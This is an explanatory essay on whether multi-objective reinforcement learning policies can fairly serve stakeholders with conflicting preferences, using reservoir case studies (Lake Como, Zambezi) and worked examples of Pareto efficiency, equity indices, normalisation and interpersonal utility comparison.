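# Whether learned multi-objective policies can respect conflicting stakeholder preferences, and how to evaluate the trade-offs fairly

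## Policies that serve several goals, and what respecting people's preferences could mean

A multi-objective policy is a rule for acting that serves several goals at once. For example, the operator of a dam at the outlet of a lake decides each day how much water to release, and every decision affects irrigation, flood risk and electricity. A computer can learn such a rule from real or simulated experience, often in the form of a neural network. The problem is harder when the goals belong to different people. Farmers downstream want the lake full by the start of the irrigation season, households on the shore want it low enough not to flood their cellars, and no release schedule fully satisfies both groups. Whether a learned policy can respect both groups' preferences depends on what the learning method can produce and on what counts as respecting them.

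### Learning with more than one reward

The learning is usually reinforcement learning, a systematic form of trial and error. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) illustrates it with a traffic signal. The signal detects the queues at a junction (the state), chooses a phase of the lights (the action) and then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Over many rounds, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total reward, called the return, rises on average.

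The standard mathematical model of this situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *multi-objective* Markov decision process changes a single item on that list. As Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define it, the reward becomes a vector with one number for each of two or more objectives. Adding the rewards up over time then gives a return vector in place of a single return:

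$$\mathbf{V}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\big]$$

Here π is the policy, the vectors **r**₁, **r**₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, and 𝔼 is the average over starting states and all later randomness.

That small change has a large consequence. Single numbers put any two policies in order, and vectors often don't. Röpke's signal has two objectives, short delays and safety on a scale from 0 to 10, and four possible settings:

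| Setting | Delay per vehicle (minutes) | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.5 |

Setting 2 is as safe as setting 3 and four minutes faster, so there is no reason to choose setting 3. One policy *Pareto-dominates* another when it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*. Settings 1, 2 and 4 are on the front, and choosing among them requires a criterion other than dominance.

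Choosing among them requires a utility function, which turns a return vector into one number that measures how good it is for a given person. The simplest kind is a weighted sum. With a weight of 0.3 on (negative) delay and 0.7 on safety, setting 1 scores 3.3 and setting 2 scores 2.5. Setting 2 scores higher than setting 1 once delay carries more than half of the weight. No choice of weights puts setting 4 first, yet a person who refuses to wait more than nine minutes and wants the safest option within that limit would pick it. Alternating evenly between settings 1 and 2 would give an average delay of nine minutes and an average safety of 8, which is better than setting 4, but only for someone who cares about averages. Using a weighted sum therefore makes an assumption about people's preferences, and it can hide options that some of them would want.

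### One policy or a set of them

When the utility function is known before training, one policy that maximises it is enough. In practice, engineers often guess the function. In the usual workflow Hayes and colleagues describe, the engineer attaches a large penalty to floods, a bonus to power output and a smaller penalty to unmet irrigation demand, trains the policy, looks at its behaviour, adjusts the numbers and trains again. They object that this process is partly blind, because doubling the reward for electricity need not double the electricity produced, and the engineer sees only the few combinations that happened to come up. They also object that, by fixing the numbers, the engineer settles a trade-off that a government or the people around the lake should decide.

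Two studies examined an industrial clutch that had to engage quickly and with little loss of torque. The first combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions on the same task and found better policies. Results from one clutch prove little about dams, but they show that researchers who stop at an acceptable policy can miss better ones.

The alternative is to train a policy set, a collection of policies with different trade-offs, and choose from it afterwards. Ideally, the set contains a best policy for every utility function a user might have. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) see the main benefit as letting the system's user, rather than its engineer, make the final choice. A policy set is also useful when preferences change. In one case that Hayes and colleagues discuss, a new government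 that weighs military spending differently can switch to another policy without waiting for retraining.

A single network can represent a whole set of policies. In *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, the network takes preference weights as an extra input, so changing the weights changes the robot's behaviour during use. Researchers evaluate such sets with summary numbers, mainly hypervolume and the expected utility metric, and each rests on its own assumptions about whose preferences count.

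This is close to a complete solution for one user with a slider, but not for a reservoir shared by people who want different things. Hayes and colleagues suggest learning a set of policies for the reservoir and letting a local council or government choose among them. That seems sensible, but it only moves the conflict from the reward function to the council or government, which still has to resolve it.

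### Objectives are not people

Much of the technical literature is about conflicting objectives, but objectives often don't match stakeholders one to one. A farmer who lives on the shore cares about both irrigation and floods, and a single number for flood risk may cover thousands of households, some of them on higher ground than others.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), a survey of problems with several decision-makers, gives the example of a group of friends choosing a holiday. They agree on the objectives: low cost, a short walk to the beach, many hours of sun, and plenty of museums nearby. Every friend gets the same return vector from whatever they book. They disagree because each values it differently, so each has a separate utility function.

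The distinction affects what "dominated" means. Suppose one trip is on the Pareto front only because it offers the most museums, and none of the friends likes museums. The trip is efficient when measured on the objectives, but another trip may well satisfy every friend more. A Pareto front over objectives can therefore contain policies that nobody affected would defend. However, as long as more of an objective never makes anyone worse off, a trip that is at least as good on all four objectives can't leave a friend less satisfied.

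Some researchers make the opposite mistake of treating one person's objectives as separate agents that vote or bargain. Hayes and colleagues object that "objectives are not agents". Voting rules exist to settle differences between people, whereas one person's objectives can differ in importance and can interact (sunshine is worth little if the beach is two hours away). A vote among them does not guarantee that the person will like the result.

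The 2019 survey singles out a special case in which the two notions match. In this case, there are as many objectives as people, and each person's utility equals one of the objectives. This simplification is useful because it makes the conflict between people easy to see.

### Who can have a policy of their own

Some conflicts disappear when each person gets a different policy. If one user of a writing assistant likes terse answers and another likes long ones, both can have what they want. The standard method for tuning language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), instead asks people to compare pairs of outputs and fits one reward to all of their choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that this treats the people as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When people really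 do disagree, fitting the reward amounts to an implicit collective decision.

Personal policies avoid that decision but have drawbacks. Few users supply enough comparisons to train their own model, so the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey either group people into clusters with a reward for each cluster, or describe each user by a few numbers that adjust a common model. With either approach, how well a policy serves someone with unusual tastes depends on how well the clusters or the common model fit them. Halpern and colleagues also report a concern that personalisation narrows what people read and confirms what they already think.

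Splitting up is also sometimes impossible. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a group that can't agree on a restaurant may do best to divide and go to two. But a national government that needs one system for all its citizens can't do this, and where separate systems do exist, they may conflict. The dam is an even plainer case, because everyone has to live with the same lake at the same level.

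Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) formalize this shared case in *Policy Aggregation*. Several people share a Markov decision process, with the same states, actions and probabilities, but each has a different reward function and so a different favourite policy. The task is to find one policy for all of them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that it is fairly clear what it means to help one person, but much less clear what it means to help several people with conflicting values.

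### Four ways to run a dam

In this invented example, three groups, A, B and C, depend on the same lake behind a dam. Training has produced four policies for operating the dam, and each group has scored each policy from 0 (useless to us) to 10 (all we could want).

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| P2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| P3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P4 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

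This is the special case with one objective per stakeholder. It also makes the strong assumption that a 5 means the same thing to each group. Alamdari and colleagues point out that economists and moral philosophers have long doubted that anyone can compare different people's satisfaction on a common scale.

None of the four policies dominates another. P4 gives A its highest score, P1 gives B its highest, and P3 gives C its highest, so no other policy can dominate any of these three. P2 gives A 6, B 6 and C 4, and no other policy dominates it because P1 gives C only 1, P3 gives A only 5, and P4 gives B only 3.

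Switching between policies doesn't help either. Any mixture of P1, P3 and P4 that keeps C at an average of 4 can use P1 at most a quarter of the time, and B then averages at most 5.75, less than the 6 that P2 provides. All four policies stay on the Pareto front even when mixtures are allowed.

### No avoidable loss, a fair share, a fair say

The most modest reading of "respect" is that nobody should lose anything needlessly, so a policy should be replaced if another would help one group and harm none. This is Pareto efficiency applied to people's scores, and it is hard to argue against. When everyone agrees on what is best, an efficient method has to choose it. The 2019 survey treats excluding dominated policies as the bare minimum, since it only requires people to help others when they lose nothing by it. But around a lake, helping one group usually hurts another. P1 leaves C with 1 out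 of 10 and is still efficient, because every alternative would lower A's or B's score. An efficient policy can therefore leave a group very badly off. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that any change will hurt somebody and that a lopsided policy will pass the test.

On a second reading, respecting preferences depends on how each group fares. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), on training one model from the feedback of several parties, warns that the average can be high even when the value for some parties is low. P1, for example, has the highest average of the four policies, 6, but also the lowest single score. One remedy is to set a floor for every group's score. With a floor of 4, P2 and P3 pass, while P1 and P4 fail. Another is to choose the policy that gives the worst-off group the highest score, which is P3.

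Either remedy has a downside that A and B can fairly complain about. Moving from P1 to P3 takes four points from A and three from B to give C four. Welfare functions combine everyone's scores into one number, which can be used to judge when such an exchange is worth making.

A fair share doesn't guarantee efficiency either. A fifth plan that scored 5, 5 and 4 would meet the floor of 4 but still be inefficient, because P3 would give C another point without lowering anyone else's score.

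Under the third reading, how a decision is made matters more than the scores. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), which studies groups that repeatedly choose among options with uncertain payoffs, proposes asking "whose preferences shaped the decision?" instead of which distribution of rewards is best. It argues that people may see a standard of fairness as illegitimate if it is imposed on them from outside. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises the purest form of this idea, from the philosopher John Rawls, which holds that when nobody can specify the just outcome in advance, whatever a just process produces is just. The same survey cites findings from legal, medical and economic settings that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they believe the process was fair. These findings are good evidence about what people accept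 but weaker evidence about what is just, since people can also accept a process that serves them badly.

Whether groups had a fair say depends on how a policy was chosen, so the same policy can meet this standard or fail it. If an engineer picks P3 alone, the result is efficient and leaves no group below 5, but none of the groups had any part in the choice. If the three groups instead vote between P1 and P3 with one vote each, P1 wins with the votes of A and B, and C gets a score of 1 despite having an equal vote.

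The choice of policy therefore depends heavily on how an equal say is defined. Alamdari and colleagues adapt an older idea from voting theory, the proportional veto, under which any share of the people can block the same share of the alternatives. For the dam, a rough version would let each group strike out the policy it likes least. A strikes out P3, B strikes out P4 and C strikes out P1. This leaves P2, which is no group's first choice and so would get no votes if each group voted for its favourite.

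All of these tests use only the columns of the table. If the people who fish the river below the dam have no column, a policy that empties the river can still be efficient, keep every listed group above the floor and be chosen by a fair vote.

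## Deciding whose interests become objectives

A learning algorithm compares policies only on the objectives someone has specified. People whose interests are left out, such as those who fish below a dam, do well only if a policy that serves the listed objectives happens to suit them too. Any harm to them is easy to miss because a chart of the results shows only the listed objectives.

### Left out, merged or badly measured

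A group's interests are most easily overlooked when none of the objectives represent them. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (2025) describes the Nile as vital to ten countries, but the four objectives in its test problem cover only Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia.

Merging several groups' interests into one total hides how each group fares. Suppose one farming district needs 90 units of water, its neighbour needs 10, and the dam can deliver 90. The total delivered is 90% of demand whether both districts get nine tenths of what they need or the large district gets everything it needs and the small one gets nothing. An algorithm that maximises the total scores both allocations equally.

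A group's objective can also measure the wrong thing. *Disaggregating for justice in a multi-purpose reservoir system* (Roefs, 2024), a master's thesis on the Zambezi in southern Africa, uses a model that represents the environment only by the shortfall in river flow at the delta. The target is 7,000 cubic metres per second in February and March and zero in all other months, so a policy that dried out the delta in August would score no worse on this objective. A poor proxy like this is especially hard to spot because the group still appears in the results and may even have an excellent score.

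An interest can also enter the problem as a constraint, a limit that no policy may break. The Zambezi model protects Victoria Falls by requiring a flow of at least 250 cubic metres per second there every month. A constraint guarantees the minimum but does not reward a policy for exceeding it.

### Lake Como with two, three, four and five objectives

In *Operationalizing equity in multipurpose water systems*, Yang, Giuliani and Castelletti (2023) measured what stakeholders lose when their interests are left out of the objectives. They designed policies for Lake Como, in northern Italy, under several lists of objectives. The lake supplies about 1,300 square kilometres of irrigated farmland. The city of Como floods easily because it stands at the lowest point of the shore, at the end of an arm with no outlet. Snowmelt fills the lake in spring and summer. Storing that water helps farmers through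 the summer but keeps the lake high for longer, which raises the risk of flooding. The lake's operator has traditionally balanced these two interests. Sailing, tourism and the ecology of the river below the lake have had much less influence on the operator's decisions.

Each policy in the study is a formula that takes three inputs each day (the lake level, the previous day's inflow and the day of the year) and returns the amount of water to release:

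$$u = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \omega_k \exp\left[-\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{(x_j-c_{j,k})^2}{b_{j,k}^2}\right]$$

Here *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the inputs and α is a constant. Each of the four terms in the sum is a bump centred on one combination of level, inflow and date. When the day's conditions are close to the centre *c*, the term adds nearly all of its weight ω to the release, and the effect fades with distance at a rate that depends on the width *b*. Twelve centres, twelve widths, four weights and the constant make 29 numbers, and those 29 numbers are the whole policy. (The actual release can differ from *u* when the law or the physical limits of the lake require it.)

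To find good values for the 29 numbers, the researchers used *evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search*. The computer draws many random sets of 29 numbers, simulates the lake under each, and scores the results on every objective. It keeps the candidates that no other candidate dominates, produces new ones by combining and slightly altering them, and repeats the cycle. *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems* (2020) explains that the final set of policies approximates the Pareto front. The most widely used older method, stochastic dynamic programming, works through the states of the system, and Roefs explains that the number of states grows exponentially as reservoirs are added. Direct search avoids this by adjusting only the policy's numbers.

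Yang and colleagues scored every policy on four objectives, each between 0 and 1:

| Objective | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Flood control | Share of days when the lake is not above the flood threshold |
| Irrigation | Share of the day's water demand that the farms receive, averaged over all days |
| Recreation | Share of days when the lake is not unusually low for the season |
| River environment | Share of days when the release is within one standard deviation of the river's natural mean flow |

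All four objectives are proxies. The flood score counts a day with the lake a centimetre above the flood threshold the same as a day with it a metre above, although the higher water does more damage to homes. An irrigation score of 0.9 can mean a tenth too little water every day or no water at all on one day in ten. Most studies only set a minimum flow for the environment, but the environment score here also penalises unnaturally high releases, because the river's ecosystem is sensitive to flows that are too low or too high.

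The researchers also defined an equity index, the standard deviation of the four scores divided by their mean:

$$\zeta = \frac{\sigma(J_F, J_I, J_R, J_E)}{\mu(J_F, J_I, J_R, J_E)}$$

The *J*s are the scores for flood control, irrigation, recreation and environment, and a lower ζ means a more even result. They then ran the search on four formulations of the problem, ten times each, with two million simulations per run, and counted the policies that scored above 0.85 on all four objectives, including any that the formulation had left out.

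| Formulation | Objectives in the search | Policies above 0.85 on all four | Share of the policy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Flood control, irrigation | 0 | 0% |
| F2 | Flood control, irrigation, equity index | 47 | 15.8% |
| F3 | All four | 30 | 4.3% |
| F4 | All four, equity index | 49 | 6.1% |

With only the two traditional objectives (F1), the search found policies that scored up to 0.99 on flood control and 0.91 on irrigation, but none reached 0.67 on recreation or 0.72 on the environment. Environmental scores were low even though the model already enforced a minimum river flow as a constraint. The most balanced F1 policy drew the lake down in late spring to make room for floods and again in summer for irrigation, which left it lower than the most balanced policies from the other formulations did.

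The lake could have been regulated without the low scores for recreation and the river, since the other three formulations all found policies that scored above 0.85 on every objective. But 0.85 is a lenient standard for floods. A policy can meet it with the lake above the flood threshold on almost 55 days a year, compared with about four under the best F1 policy for flood control. People in Como could reasonably refuse to call a policy that allows so many flood days a compromise.

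### Why an evenness score helped the river

Surprisingly, F2's search produced policies that did very well on the environment, even though it had no environment objective, only the equity index.

In a made-up example, three sectors score 0.9 and the fourth scores 0.6, which gives an index of about 0.16. Raising the lowest score to 0.7 improves the index to 0.10. Raising one of the high scores to 1.0 worsens it to 0.18, although one sector gains and none loses. The index therefore improves if the lowest sector catches up or if the leading sectors fall back towards it. If all four sectors scored 0.6, the index would be zero, its best possible value.

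At Lake Como, the environment has the lowest maximum score of the four objectives, so the scores can be both high and even only if the environment is close to its maximum. Yang and colleagues found that in the 5% of F2 policies with the best index, all four scores were close to 0.88. That was about the maximum for the environment, but for flood control it was a large drop from 0.99, to roughly 44 days a year above the threshold. Across all the policies in the study, the index varied mainly with the spread of the scores and much less with their mean.

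The index helped a neglected sector here because that sector happened to have the lowest ceiling. A neglected sector with a score already near the average would have gained little.

### Changing the scale changes who gains

Equal scores can mean unequal treatment when objectives have different achievable ranges. Yang and colleagues give the example of a flood score that can range from 0.7 to 1.0 and an environment score that can range from 0.6 to 0.9. If both are 0.85, the environment score is near the top of its range, while the flood score is only halfway up. In the second half of the study, they therefore used a value function to convert each score into a satisfaction level between 0 and 1, and computed the index from those levels instead.

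They compared three versions of the index within F2. The first used raw scores and favoured the environment, for the reason just given. The second used a linear value function, which sets the lowest score found for each objective to 0 and the highest to 1. This shifted the advantage from the environment to flood control and, to some degree, irrigation. The third used curved value functions that counted flood control and irrigation as satisfied only when their scores were high. Compared with the linear version, it raised flood control and recreation and lowered irrigation and the environment.

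The mean of the four scores hardly differed among the three versions. Changing the scale mostly moved benefits from one sector to another, so whoever chooses the value functions also affects which sectors benefit, perhaps without knowing it. The choice between linear and curved functions made less difference in F4, where every sector also had its own objective. That is a good reason to give a group a separate objective instead of representing its interests only through an index.

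Yang and colleagues invented the curved functions themselves, to test how sensitive the index was, and didn't try to represent the views of real people around the lake. The whole study is a simulation of one lake with one operator. Its objectives also stand for sectors, so all the farmers on 1,300 square kilometres share a single number. The results are strong evidence that the list of objectives and the scale can decide who gains, but they can't tell the operator which policy the farmers, sailors or residents would accept. (Whether one group's 0.8 can be compared with another's at all is a further problem.)

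The choice of fairness principle can matter as much as the scale. In *Operationalizing Equity in Quantitative Water Resources Systems Modeling*, Mohamed, Bierkens and colleagues (2026) planned the water supply of Brazil's Federal District under three principles: do the best for the worst-off, maximise the total benefit, or bring everyone up to a sufficient level. They report that switching principles can fundamentally shift the trade-offs and change which plans appear to perform well.

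### Splitting a total by place

Planners often set targets for a whole region when the effects are local. In Mexico City, heavy pumping has drained the aquifer and made the ground sink, which particularly threatens the water supply of poor communities. *Evaluating Aquifer Management Objectives against Socioeconomic Indicators to Understand Differential Impacts* (Mautner and Herman, 2024) compares four planning objectives at three spatial resolutions and checks the results against indicators of social disadvantage. Mautner and Herman found that pumping policies chosen for regional performance can neglect marginalised communities. Grouping areas by residents' social conditions showed the effects more accurately.

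Roefs went further on the Zambezi and built the split into the search. The basic model has three objectives: the total hydropower shortfall of five reservoirs, the total irrigation shortfall of eight districts, and the flow at the delta. Roefs also ran versions that kept these three and added a separate objective for each reservoir (8 objectives in total), each district (11), or both (16). The table gives each district's shortfall as a share of its demand, averaged over three policies: the best for hydropower, the best for irrigation, and the best for the delta.

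| District | Demand (m³/s) | Shortfall, 3 objectives | Shortfall, 11 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kafue-Zambezi | 100.08 | 42% | 42% |
| Itezhitezhi | 36.42 | 46% | 52% |
| Shire-Zambezi | 31.31 | 0% | 40% |
| Kariba | 19.11 | 3% | 48% |
| Batoka Gorge | 7.24 | 49% | 1% |
| Kafue Gorge Lower | 3.59 | 7% | 42% |
| Mphanda Nkuwa | 1.74 | 24% | 30% |
| Cahora Bassa | 0.05 | 25% | 17% |

In the column for three objectives, the total hides a large gap between districts. Under the same policies, Shire-Zambezi gets all the water it needs and Batoka Gorge gets about half. The total hides this gap even though the model corrects for district size by dividing each district's shortfall by its own demand before adding them up. Without that step, the Cahora Bassa district, which needs about one two-thousandth as much water as Kafue-Zambezi, would barely have affected the total.

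Separate objectives greatly helped Batoka Gorge, but five other districts did worse, three of them much worse. Roefs expected small districts and small reservoirs to benefit from objectives of their own, but reports that the results did not confirm this. The district shortfalls total 1.96 with three objectives and between 2.69 and 3.02 in the runs with more. All five reservoirs also fell further short of their power targets in all of those runs, including the ones that gave each reservoir its own objective.

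More recent work on the same river splits the benefits by country and adds a measure of inequality instead of a long list of objectives. In *Enhancing Robustness and Addressing Inequities through Operational Flexibility*, Castelletti, Arnold and Giuliani (2025) include that measure, the Atkinson index, in the search and apply it to the hydropower benefits of the countries that share the Zambezi. The same three researchers published a follow-up in *Nature Water* in 2026. Their university, Politecnico di Milano, reports in *Managing water more equitably without compromising efficiency* (2026) that the method made the system significantly more equitable with very limited losses in total hydropower. On the Mekong, Fontana concluded in *Exploring inter-country equity in Mekong River basin hydropower generation* that drastically cutting inequity between countries requires making the Atkinson index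 an objective in its own right. These studies reveal little about inequality within a country, however, because a district like Batoka Gorge could run dry without changing a national hydropower figure.

### More objectives make the search harder

Every added objective makes good policies harder to find, which gives engineers a practical reason to keep the list short. Roefs kept the three totals in every run, so a perfect search would still have found the policies with the lowest totals, whatever else was on the list. In practice, the runs with 3 and 8 objectives settled within 200,000 simulations, but those with 11 and 16 had not settled after 500,000 and still behaved erratically at a million, the limit of the available computing time. Poor convergence can't fully explain the worse results from longer lists, because the run with 8 objectives settled and still did worse than the run with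 3. Its search may have stopped improving before it found the best policies.

The same difficulty appeared at Lake Como with only four objectives. F2 had a higher best environment score than F3, even though only F3 optimised the environment directly. A referee asked whether the F3 search had failed. Yang and colleagues replied that evolutionary algorithms often perform poorly with four or more objectives, because the number of policies that no other policy dominates grows so quickly. They also looked at the ten runs separately and found that the typical best environment score was almost the same in F2 and F3. They then ran a new formulation, F3b, which dropped recreation and kept flood control, irrigation and the environment, and it beat F2 on the environment. Optimising the environment directly does work, but adding recreation, which conflicts strongly with the other aims, made the best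 environment policies harder to reach.

This also affects how to read the counts of 47, 30 and 49. Any policy above 0.85 on all four objectives is either on the true Pareto front of F3 or dominated by one that is, which must also be above 0.85 on all four. A perfect F3 search would therefore have matched or beaten all 47 of F2's compromises. F3 found fewer because its search was spread over a much larger front. The percentages imply about 700 policies in its set, against about 300 for F2. The small advantage of F4 over F3 is harder to interpret. Adding the equity index may have guided the search towards the middle of the front. It may also have kept policies that are more even only because some sector does worse and none does better, and the count can't separate these two effects.

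The objection is a good reason to improve searches and choose objectives carefully, but a weak reason to leave people out. F1's search was the easiest of the four, yet it produced no acceptable compromise. The equity index is an intermediate option that adds one objective instead of two. Its drawback, as another referee pointed out, is that the index is itself a merged objective, so someone has to decide how it combines the sectors before seeing any of the alternatives.

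IN-WOP, a research project with case studies in France, Italy and Tunisia, argues that merged objectives favour the status quo and provoke resistance from people who can't find their own concerns in them. Its Seine model avoids the large search by treating each flood or drought threshold at each place as a separate objective and solving for each one alone. From these solutions it estimates the risk of missing each threshold for any day of the year and any reservoir level. The operating rule then gives priority to the thresholds most at risk, with a degree of caution that the stakeholders choose. Every town keeps its own objective, but the rule still has to rank one town's flood risk against another's risk of drought.

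A less demanding safeguard is to search with a short list of objectives and then score the finished policies, group by group, on everything the list left out. Yang and colleagues did this with F1, and the scores immediately showed the damage to recreation and the river. No policy in the F1 set was good for all four sectors, so the only remedy was to change the objectives and run the search again.

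## Measuring how satisfied each stakeholder is

To score a policy group by group, an evaluator needs a measure of how well it serves each group. The simplest is the policy's score on that group's objective, but there are several others, and different measures lead to different choices among the four dam policies.

### Six measures for one group and one policy

Let $s_i(\pi)$ be the score of group *i* under policy $\pi$, and let $s_i^*$ be the highest score that any available policy gives the group. For the dam, $s_i^*$ is 10 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C.

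| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw return | $s_i(\pi)$ | How much better the group could have done |
| Share of best | $s_i(\pi)/s_i^*$ | How poor the group's best option is |
| Regret | $s_i^*-s_i(\pi)$ | Whether the loss leaves the group comfortable or destitute |
| Gain over a fallback | $s_i(\pi)-s_i(\pi_0)$ | Whether the fallback was fair |
| Threshold | 1 if $s_i(\pi)\ge\tau_i$, otherwise 0 | How far the group is above or below the line |
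| Reported satisfaction | $\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} a_{ik}(\pi)$ | What people have learned to put up with |

Here π₀ is the fallback (such as current practice), τ is the threshold, and the *a*s are the answers of the *n* group members willing to give one. The next table applies the measures to the dam, with P4 as current practice and a threshold of 60% of each group's best. Each cell lists A, B and C in that order.

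| Policy | Raw score | Share of best | Regret | Gain over P4 | All groups at 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9, 8, 1 | 0.90, 1.00, 0.20 | 1, 0, 4 | −1, +5, −1 | No |
| P2 | 6, 6, 4 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 | 4, 2, 1 | −4, +3, +2 | Yes |
| P3 | 5, 5, 5 | 0.50, 0.63, 1.00 | 5, 3, 0 | −5, +2, +3 | No |
| P4 | 10, 3, 2 | 1.00, 0.38, 0.40 | 0, 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | No |

A raw return keeps the units of its objective, such as flood days, so people can check it. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a robot that smashes a vase. With one combined reward, the robot's owner can learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 less. With separate returns, the owner can see that swerving would have saved the vase but made a collision with the family dog 0.5% more likely, and decide whether the robot chose badly. A utility function still has to convert each return into a level of satisfaction,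 because a farmer's first thousand cubic metres of water may save the crop, while the next thousand only improve it a little. The dam scores don't need this conversion because the groups gave them directly.

P3 has the highest minimum raw score, since every group gets 5. P2 has the highest minimum share of a group's best score, at 0.6. Which measure to trust depends on why C never scores any policy above 5. On a scale from "useless to us" to "all we could want", a 5 may mean that every available policy serves C poorly. In that case, C's share of 1.0 under P3 makes a mediocre result look perfect. But C's members may simply score more harshly than A's, and then using shares is a sensible correction. The scores are identical in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right. Shares also fail when scores are negative, as costs are. If the best possible score is −2, a worse policy that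 scores −4 gets a share of 2.

Regret measures the loss in points. The largest regret of any group is 4 under P1 and P2, and 5 under P3 and P4, so P3, which ranked first on the lowest raw score, is joint last on largest regret. A's fall from 10 to 6 under P2 and C's fall from 5 to 1 under P1 both count as a regret of 4, although C ends up with almost nothing. Adding up the regrets adds no information, since the total regret is always 23 minus the total score.

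People use the gain over a fallback to judge whether a deal is better for them than no deal. If the dam operator currently follows P4, P1 is the gentlest change because no group loses more than one point. If the operator currently follows P3, the gentlest change is P2. A does best under P4, so using P4 as the baseline makes almost any fairer policy seem to harm A.

Thresholds are easy to explain and to promise, but the choice of threshold can decide the outcome. Requiring 60% of each group's best leaves only P2. At 50%, P3 also passes, and at 61% no policy does. A threshold can also constrain another objective. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives methods that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group, and applies them to people's real preferences about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution and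 chatbot responses.

Asking people how satisfied they are can uncover concerns that nobody turned into an objective. Averages over a handful of people are noisy, but adaptation is the more serious problem. Amartya Sen's *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999) argues that people who live with lasting deprivation often take pleasure in small things and adjust their desires to what seems feasible. A village that has gone without reliable water for generations may therefore report a satisfaction of 5 where its neighbours would report a 1 with the same supply, and an evaluator who takes both answers at face value will send the water to the neighbours.

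### Why the groups need a common scale

If group C had used a scale from 0 to 30 instead of 0 to 10, all its scores would be three times as large.

| Policy | A | B | C × 3 | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| P2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| P3 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| P4 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 19 | 3 |

P3 now has the largest total instead of P1, and P2 has the highest minimum instead of P3. But C still ranks the policies in the same order and would make the same choices between them, so we can't tell from its behaviour which set of numbers is the right one to add to A's and B's.

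Tripling C's scores doesn't affect its shares of the best, because its best score triples too, but adding a constant to the scores does. If C adds 10 to all its original scores, its share under P1 rises from 0.2 to 0.73, and the policy with the highest minimum share becomes P1 instead of P2. Regret, by contrast, changes when scores are multiplied but not when a constant is added.

### Stretching every group to the same range

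A popular remedy is range normalisation, which sets each group's worst score to 0 and its best to 1:

$$n_i(\pi)=\frac{s_i(\pi)-s_i^{\min}}{s_i^{\max}-s_i^{\min}}$$

The linear value function in the Lake Como study normalised each group's scores, so the results stay the same if a group multiplies all its scores by a positive constant or adds a constant to them. A democratic argument for the method is that it gives every group the same range of influence, much as a ballot does.

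The range, however, depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a fifth policy to the dam's four, and it scores 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. Nobody would choose it, since P1 is just as good for C and far better for A and B.

| Policy | A | B | C | Total with four policies | Total with five policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| P2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 2.10 |
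| P3 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.13 |
| P4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.63 |

The columns for A, B and C show the normalised scores with four policies. When a fifth policy is added, P3 replaces P1 as the policy with the largest total. The fifth policy widens A's range from 5 points to 10 and B's from 5 to 8, so each of their points counts for less, while C's range stays at 4. Anyone who controls the list of policies can therefore change the result by adding one that nobody wants.

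Evaluators can prevent this by taking the range over everything the dam could physically do. The endpoints may then come from absurd policies, such as keeping the gates shut all year, but nobody can move them by editing the list.

A more serious problem is that normalisation hides how much each stakeholder has at stake. Suppose a sailing club's scores run from 7.0 to 7.2, depending on whether its season lasts a day longer, and a village's run from 0 to 10, depending on whether it has drinking water. After normalisation, both run from 0 to 1, so losing a day of sailing counts as much as losing the water supply. On the original scale, the regret would be 0.2 for the club and 10 for the village, but these numbers are comparable only if a point means roughly the same to both.

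### Can anyone compare two people's satisfaction?

Economists have argued for almost a century about whether comparing different people's satisfaction means anything. Lionel Robbins (1932) held that no evidence can settle such comparisons. Observers who disagree about whether a man prefers one thing to another can ask him or watch what he chooses. But if they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000, asking both men doesn't help, since each may claim to feel more. Testing their blood doesn't help either, because it wouldn't measure satisfaction.

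Robbins gave the example of a visitor who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. People could call this claim hateful, Robbins wrote, but they could not show that it was objectively wrong. Whether we multiply C's scores by 3 or leave them unchanged, we make the same kind of claim about how one stakeholder's satisfaction compares with another's.

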